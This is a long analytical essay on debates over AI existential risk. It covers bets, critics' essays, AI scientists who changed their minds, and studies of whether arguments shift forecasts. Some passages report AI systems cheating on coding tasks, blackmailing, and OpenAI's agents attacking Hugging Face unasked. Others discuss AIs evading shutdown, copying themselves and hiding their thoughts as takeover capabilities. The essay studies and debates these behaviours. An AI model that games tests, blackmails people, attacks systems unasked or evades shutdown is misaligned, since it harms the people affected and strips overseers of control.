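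Cowen is right about anyone who expects years of visible disasters before extinction. But in "AI 2027" the economy booms until the AIs attack, and a person who expects that has no use for put options. Investors could also believe in the danger and still hold shares, because shares pay well in the futures where their owners are alive. The fall in share prices after the executives' warnings in September could reflect fear of regulation as easily as fear of extinction.

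Bryan Caplan, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, found a way to bet on extinction itself. Writing at Econlib in 2013, he had given two reasons to "yawn" at superintelligence: clever people don't make themselves cleverer, and self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Cegłowski and Chollet later made similar objections.

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives.

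What the bet with Yudkowsky shows about Caplan's beliefs depends on what return he could have earned on the money elsewhere. At 2% a year after inflation, the bet was good for him if he put the chance of doom below 35%. At 5%, he had to put it below 6%. Yudkowsky joked that he hoped to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world, so his side of the bet is not a clean measure of his beliefs either. Caplan has fared worse in a bet with the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get top marks on most of Caplan's economics exams by 2029. Within months, GPT-4 got an A on one of them.

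### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett later wrote the sharpest version of the complaint about evidence with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The three ran Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and critics had told them they would destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published two months earlier, and said it offered parables instead of a theory that data could refute.

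The book's online appendix lists cases of AI behaving badly, such as cheating on coding tasks, blackmail and antisemitic rants, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues replied that people do all of these things. They compared suspecting friendly AIs of hiding their motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office. They argued that such suspicions could be true, but that nobody should believe them without specific evidence.

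They also rejected the comparison with evolution. They argued that natural selection can change only genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so it is more like raising a child. A child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will probably come to think so too. Finally, they denied that people get only one try at making AI safe. Microsoft can't conquer the world, even though no one could easily shut it down. They expected AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people could find and fix problems.

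Commenters under the essay replied that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so requiring evidence first means waiting too long. One pointed out that AI's motives need not be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a disaster. The cookie comparison also leaves out why we trust colleagues, which is partly that we know a lot about people in general and that a poisoner would be caught. Neither reason applies to a new kind of mind that might be powerful enough not to care about being caught.

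But the charge of unfalsifiability is partly justified. If a theory says that AI will behave well until it can win, good behaviour before then is evidence neither for nor against it. Barnett and colleagues' own claim, that gradual repair will be enough, is just as hard to test before the most dangerous systems exist. Some parts of each view can be tested earlier. Barnett and colleagues wrote that people "rarely, if ever" catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that remains true. Eight months after their essay, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unasked, which fits the book's claim that training produces behaviour nobody intended. People noticed the attack and could respond to it, as Barnett and colleagues expected.

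### Measured numbers and guesses

Economists have supplied part of what Cowen wanted. They can calculate how a society should respond to a given risk, but they have no tested model of how AI would cause a catastrophe. The inputs to their calculations vary greatly in quality.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Value of a year of life | Pay for dangerous jobs and spending on safety |
| Curvature of utility | Studies of saving and risk-taking, which disagree |
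| Link between growth and interest rates | A few decades of data, with no growth near 30% |
| Growth from advanced AI | Assumption: 10% in Jones's model, 30% in Chow and colleagues' |
| Yearly risk of extinction | Judgement |

The calculations do show which disagreements about the last row matter. In Jones's simple model, with 10% growth and no gain in lifespan, a society should not start using AI if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%. People who put that risk at 3% and 30% would therefore choose the same policy, much as Ngo said. Below 1.7%, how long to continue depends on the curvature chosen. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases would accept a higher risk than the limit in either calculation.

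## AI scientists who changed their minds

Patel changed his forecast after AI began solving famous mathematical problems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter, who are much better known, had announced a similar change in 2023. All three had known for years that machines might one day surpass people, but had thought it too far off to worry about.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton spent his career building neural networks, and MIT Sloan reports that he long thought computer models were weaker than the brain. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he expected nothing like human-level AI before 2070. He was already pessimistic about controlling it, and the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

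In early 2023 Hinton made up a joke and asked PaLM, a Google language model, to explain it, which it did correctly. One joke is a small sample, but Hinton had chosen the test before he knew the result. He had been telling people for years that AI would not be able to explain jokes for a long time. He also noticed that PaLM was far simpler than a brain. He left Google that spring to speak freely, and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune (2023)). He now expected them to do so within 5 to 20 years.

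Hinton said he changed his mind because he had underrated an advantage of digital computers. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he compares them with analog machines that work more like brains. An analog machine uses very little energy because it exploits the quirks of its own hardware, but nobody can move what it has learned to another machine. Digital computers use much more energy but can all run exactly the same model.

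Identical copies of a neural network can pool what they learn. A network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Suppose 10,000 copies each read a different book, and each computes a change to its own weights. If one copy's change would raise a certain weight by 0.3 and another's would lower it by 0.1, the average is a rise of 0.1. Every copy then makes the average of all 10,000 changes, so the copies stay identical and each has learned something from every book. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so the strength of a connection in one would mean nothing in another.

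In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits at a time. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, according to Bengio, so a person would have to talk nonstop for about 800 years to pass on as much. Hinton thinks this is one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person (University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*).

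This is a good argument for claim 1, ability, though part of the advantage only makes up for language models needing far more text than a child ever hears. But it is not a reason to think that a machine that knows more would be dangerous. Hinton relies on claim 4 for that. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says that even without a bad actor, an AI might derive sub-goals that make it want to get rid of people.

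Hinton's stated probabilities have changed less than his predicted dates. The figures below come from Alexander, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) and Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

| Date | Hinton's estimate of catastrophe | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10–50% | Not stated |
| July 2025 | 20% | 20 years |
| September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Perhaps ten years or less |
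| October 2026 | 10–20% | Coming decades |

A 20% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 1.1% a year, and a 10% risk over ten years is almost the same. Hinton puts little weight on the precise numbers. He told the BBC in September 2026 that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, and that he was sure only that an estimate of 1% would be silly.

That month Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. At least one was wrong, because Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. He has since admitted that he did not fully understand their work (CEOInterviews). Hinton replied to Huang that he was warning of a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That comparison fits someone who can wait for the next bus, but a very ill person might still board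 if it were the only way to reach a hospital. Jones's model describes roughly that choice.

Hinton has also changed his mind about whether AI was worth building. In 2023 he said that, because AI could do wonderful things, he did not want to stop its development. In November 2026 he said that humanity might have been better off without it (Αρσενίου (2026), in *Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*). Later that month he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

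### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio had encountered the full argument for existential risk by 2019, when he read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and restated Russell's position in the Facebook thread. In his August 2023 essay, he recalls that he understood the argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he did not see how anyone could design safety measures for machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

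When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then showed progress at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had expected such progress to require a new ingredient, and had spent over two years on a method that might supply it. OpenAI, however, had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He concluded that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away.

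He first worried about misuse, because anyone could cheaply retrain a harmless model for a harmful purpose, and programmers were already turning chatbots into agents that acted on the internet. He told WNYC Studios that he signed the open letter calling for a pause because of the unexpected rise in AI's abilities. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

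Bengio also explained why he had disregarded the risks of AI for so long. He said that people want to believe their work does good, so they brush aside the possibility that it might be destructive or look for reassuring arguments. He wrote that he could not ignore what might happen to his grandson, who was 20 months old. He told TIME that the experience was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

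Bengio wrote his FAQ on catastrophic risks partly to test his new view, saying he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry" (Bengio). He argued that an AI need not have a body or surpass people at everything to be dangerous, since it could pay or manipulate people to act for it. He also argued that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention. In his August essay, he illustrates this with a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Although Fermi's approach suits scientists deciding what to claim, Szilard's is better suited to governments deciding what to prepare for.

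In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build an AI system that makes honest predictions and has no goals, an idea he and LeCun have argued about.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter was already afraid of superhuman machines when he spoke at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, but he thought forecasts of their arrival were far too early. In the summer of 2023, he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, how that belief had changed. He had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and had expected such rigid machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the fluidity of a human mind. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began answering difficult questions and writing poetry. He said it was traumatic to have some of his most basic beliefs collapse.

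He had also expected deep thinking to need loops, in which a system's output feeds back into it, and was astonished that signals in language models travel in only one direction. This is true while a model produces a single word, but the model then reads that word along with everything before it, so there is a loop from each word to the next.

Hofstadter didn't think systems like ChatGPT were reliable. He mentioned a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1, since 4 is even. The Decoder (2023) quotes him calling it a "deep mistake" to treat such systems as authorities about the world. But he was frightened by how fast they were improving. He thought it might be acceptable for machines to succeed humanity over hundreds of years, but not over a few.

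He considered it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he spoke more about humanity becoming insignificant, as unable to understand its successors as cockroaches are to understand people. He felt "diminished" by the thought that the mind might be simpler than he had believed. Alignment research could not address that loss, which would remain even if AI never harmed anyone.

### Geoffrey Irving and the resignations

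Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a post he has since left. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (3 October 2026), Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He called for a pause and thought that people's actions over the following two to ten years would decide the outcome.

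Irving argued that an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He considered these very close to what companies deliberately train for (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). He meant the 50% figure to show that the most basic questions about AI were unresolved and would probably stay so until it was too late, and did not claim it was precise. Answering one of those questions could change the estimate a lot in either direction.

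The essay is good evidence of Irving's current views but weak evidence that he changed his mind, because he had already been thinking about what could go wrong with AI for almost a decade. In 2018 he proposed, with Christiano and Amodei, that two AI systems should debate each other in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise AI systems smarter than they are. He may have become more worried, or more willing to publish the number.

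The same caution applies to other people on Alexander's list of insiders who left to warn the public. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, and Coxon, who puts it above 10% within a decade, gave up a great deal to speak out, which shows they were sincere. But people can resign because their opinion of their employer has changed, even if their opinion of AI has not.

Surveys are a better guide to whether researchers in general changed their minds, though they don't settle it. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, over half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In 2023, the median was 5% on one question and 10% on another about loss of control, so a difference in wording could account for the whole apparent increase from 5%.

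### Growing less worried

Alexander Turner, who proved theorems about power-seeking in AI, later concluded that a trained system does not necessarily adopt its reward as its goal. By 2024 he was much less pessimistic about alignment.

Hinton has also become slightly more optimistic in the past year or two, according to CEOInterviews, because he thinks people might be able to design AI that cares about them, or AI that only answers questions. Returning to the example he gave in 2015, he suggested giving AI a "maternal instinct", so that "they will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune (2025)). Nobody knows how to build such an instinct. Even if the plan worked, a mother decides what is best for her baby, so people might live comfortably but never again make their own important decisions, which Cappelen and colleagues would count as a catastrophe.

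Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research at LawZero had convinced him that people can build AI without hidden goals. But Constantin reports that in October he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

All three became more hopeful because of ideas about how to build AI or how training works, not because they decided AI was less capable than they had feared. There may be many more like them, because researchers who stop worrying usually keep working and attract less attention than those who resign in protest.

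### What would move Yann LeCun

LeCun has watched the same progress as Hinton and Bengio but remains unworried. Several of his remarks amount to conditions for taking the danger seriously. In 2019 he wanted to see at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that intelligent behaviour requires understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models could do these only in a very primitive way, if at all. That May he wrote on X that people needed the beginning of a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before they rushed to control AI much smarter than themselves.

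Some of this has happened. Language models now reason and plan at length, and OpenAI's agents acted autonomously enough to attack Hugging Face. LeCun can still argue that no model understands the physical world the way a cat does, and he left Meta to build systems that do.

If his conditions were met, he would consider the discussion timely, but he might still not be worried. He blamed the attack on bad engineering, which people can say about almost any accident afterwards. A fairer test would be a system of his own design, built by competent engineers with the guardrails he recommends. If it still escaped those guardrails, he would have to find another explanation.

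LeCun's theory of intelligence also affects what counts as evidence for him. Suppose two scientists each give a 20% chance that human-level AI is near. The first thinks a fluent chatbot has an 80% chance of appearing if human-level AI is near and a 10% chance if it is far off. After seeing ChatGPT, she should raise her estimate to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. The second agrees on the 80% but thinks language is one of the easier abilities, so he gives the chatbot a 60% chance even if human-level AI is far off. His estimate should rise only to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.48), or 25%.

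### What changed their minds

The table sorts the reasons people gave. Hinton credits the work of Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, with convincing him that the risk was serious.

| Person | New capability | New argument | A colleague | Personal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, more worried | PaLM explained his joke | Copies can share weights | Grosse | Not prominent |
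| Bengio, more worried | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Digital minds learn faster | Hinton, in a May 2023 talk | His grandson |
| Hofstadter, more worried | Go, translation, chatbots | Not prominent | Not prominent | His view of human worth |
| Turner, less worried | Not prominent | Reward need not become the goal | Not prominent | Not prominent |
| Hinton, slightly less worried | Not prominent | AI might care for people | Not prominent | Not prominent |
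| Bengio, less worried | Not prominent | A predictor can lack goals | Not prominent | Not prominent |

In every case of growing alarm, AI had gained new capabilities, and the order of events suggests that this mattered. Bengio knew Russell's argument for more than three years and carried on as before. Hinton doubted in 2015 that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, but he kept trying to build one until 2023. Neither found the argument sufficient reason to change course until such machines seemed close.

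More capable AI was not enough by itself to make researchers worry, since thousands used ChatGPT and stayed calm. It mostly affected people who already half-accepted the argument for existential risk and were calm only because they thought the danger was distant. LeCun is calm because he expects engineers to make AI safe, and a more capable chatbot gives him little evidence about whether they will succeed. By 2023 he, like Hinton and Bengio, expected advanced AI sooner than he had before, but only the other two became worried.

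People also can't always accurately report the reasons for their own choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% picked the pair on the far right, and 12% picked the pair on the far left. Shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and almost none thought position had mattered. A scientist may likewise attribute a change of mind to a new result without noticing the influence of a friend or a change of job.

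Accounts of how AI scientists changed their minds in 2023 sometimes conflict or make the change sound more sudden than it was. Bengio wrote that his immediate reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures, but TIME described his reaction as "visceral". A BBC headline claimed that he had said he felt "lost", which he denied. Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it sounded, since Mitchell, his former student, recalls him telling a room of Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified". Hinton has recalled that he used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, but the University of Oxford (2024) reported after a lecture that he had thought it could take up to a century.

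Statements from before a change of mind are therefore better evidence than later memories of it. Hinton had no change of mind to explain when he gave an interview in 2015, and he already doubted then that people could control a superintelligence. What he mainly revised in 2023 was his estimate of when one would arrive.

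## Whether debates change minds: the studies

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter explained their changes of mind afterwards, and people often misremember why their views changed. Researchers can get more reliable evidence by recording people's beliefs before and after they argue. Several teams have done this with AI risk since 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", Tetlock's word for people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, revised them over four stages, and wrote out their reasons.

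The institute gave prizes to participants whose reasons were persuasive. It could not reward accurate forecasts about 2100 in the usual way, because nobody will know the outcome for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already named slow feedback as a reason ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly. The institute therefore also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored them higher the closer they came. If the superforecasters' median was 0.4%, a guess of 0.5% scored higher than a guess of 5%, whatever the participants themselves believed about AI.

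The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the final medians. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

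Participants gave several explanations. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, where he had forgotten his own reasoning by the time feedback arrived. Another commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. It noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That is weak evidence of bias, because a person who expects AI to behave well until it is powerful would forecast in the same way. It is more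 telling that the most worried participants also overestimated how worried everybody else was.

Part of the gap came from different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AI able to replace all human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was then six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement remained.

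### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

Some readers thought the superforecasters had never properly understood the argument for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The institute paid both groups by the hour to argue for eight weeks on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls.

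| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question (end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
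| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the worried group's forecasts. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the reaction of governments and the public to GPT-4, which had just come out. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which the study did not count because it defined catastrophe as extinction or an almost total and permanent collapse.

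Misunderstanding does not explain the result well either, because by the end each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics had argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Eight weeks of argument did not settle this dispute over the burden of proof, which also separates Carlsmith's six steps from the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues.

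Nearly everyone expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century, but the table shows that the groups differed on what would happen next. The median sceptic expected humans to remain in charge for centuries afterwards, while the median worried participant expected them to lose that position within about 20 years. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

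### Looking for a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on the best of them. The strongest question was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

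An example shows why good cruxes are rare. Suppose a worried person puts the chance that testers will find these abilities at 50%, and a sceptic puts it at 10%.

| | Worried person's p(doom) | Sceptic's p(doom) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| If they don't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

If the true chance of a discovery is 30%, the gap between the two people's forecasts will average 14 points once the answer is known, so the question narrows their disagreement. But if both had given the same chance of a discovery, the gap would still average 19 points, because each person's forecast today is the average of their possible later forecasts. A question therefore narrows a disagreement only if the two sides expect different answers, or if one answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two. The sceptics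 and the worried group often expected similar things in the near term.

The sceptics' low forecasts also limited the movement. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Some popular topics were poor cruxes, including AI's effect on the economy over the next few years and its progress at many particular tasks. The most useful questions for the worried group were about alignment research. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded the sceptics, so the most useful questions for them were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be such a case, and it would be worth asking the same 11 sceptics again.

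Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have noticed new evidence, but it also means a whole group can keep its view while its members wait for one another.

### What AI experts know about the argument

Experts who have never studied the subject might still change their minds, even though people who spent 80 hours on it barely did. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and got 111 replies. Of these respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind claim 4, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Even the alignment problem was unfamiliar to 33%. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had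 heard of instrumental convergence, but that was the share who knew it well or fairly well.

Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. One saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Experts in the first cluster knew less about safety research, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was a weak −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety.

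Half of the experts (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most of them didn't know the term for this idea. 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning.

Field then gave each expert one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings: Russell's reply on Edge, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts found Russell's reply the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 experts reached this stage, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

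### An evening at Harvard

A live audience changed its views more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. The event took about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 in the room, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

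The median estimate of the risk, assuming that nobody restrains the AI companies, rose from 50% to 70%. It rose that much because people had to choose one of seven ranges, so a few who moved out of the middle range were enough to shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
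|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less changed their views more, which is consistent with the forecasters' stubbornness. However, Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. It had no comparison group. Participants may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and nobody asked them again weeks later. No opponent spoke, so the newcomers may simply have moved towards the only advocate they heard, and an hour with Pinker might have moved them the other way.

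### What an audience vote measures

In Oxford-style debates, such as those at Jane Street and in Toronto, the side that gains votes during the evening wins. The audience is self-selected, as it was at Harvard, and the net change understates how many people changed their answers. At Harvard, 35 people did, but a debate organiser would have announced only the net gain of 23.

The rule also rewards dishonesty in the first vote. Suppose 640 people in a hall of 1,000 support a motion and 360 oppose it. If 30 opponents pretend to support it in the first vote, the result is 67% to 33%. If they then vote honestly at the end, the result is 64% to 36%, and the opponents win by three points although nobody has changed their mind. The Munk debate had these same percentages. There is no reason to think anybody cheated in Toronto, but dishonest first votes from 3% of the audience could have produced the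 same swing. Tracking each person's ballots would not expose the cheating, because someone who lied in the first vote would have the same pair of ballots as someone who changed their mind.

### Duels, letters and bets

Pinker had similar doubts when Alexander challenged him in September 2026 to a debate with an audience vote. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. Staged debates, Pinker wrote, are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thought they turn a complicated issue into a choice between two sides, favour clever put-downs, and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one such debate, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he did not think anybody had learned much.

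Alexander agreed that in-person debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said that had never been his aim. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and he wanted to read it back to him on stage and watch him try to defend it. This is a better reason for a debate than Pinker acknowledged, because avoiding an awkward question is more obvious in front of an audience than in an open letter.

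The studies give little reason to expect that writing produces agreement, although letters give people time to think. The 2022 tournament took place largely in writing, and one participant said that he had often changed his views in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread. The 2023 project added calls, and the groups still ended far apart. Researchers in other fields report more success when opponents design a study together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried this reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

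Pinker accepted that bets on verifiable predictions are useful. Joint forecasts can also be verified, and they let many people answer the same question. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

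This supports the experts on how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't show that they were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long run than inaccurate ones. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.
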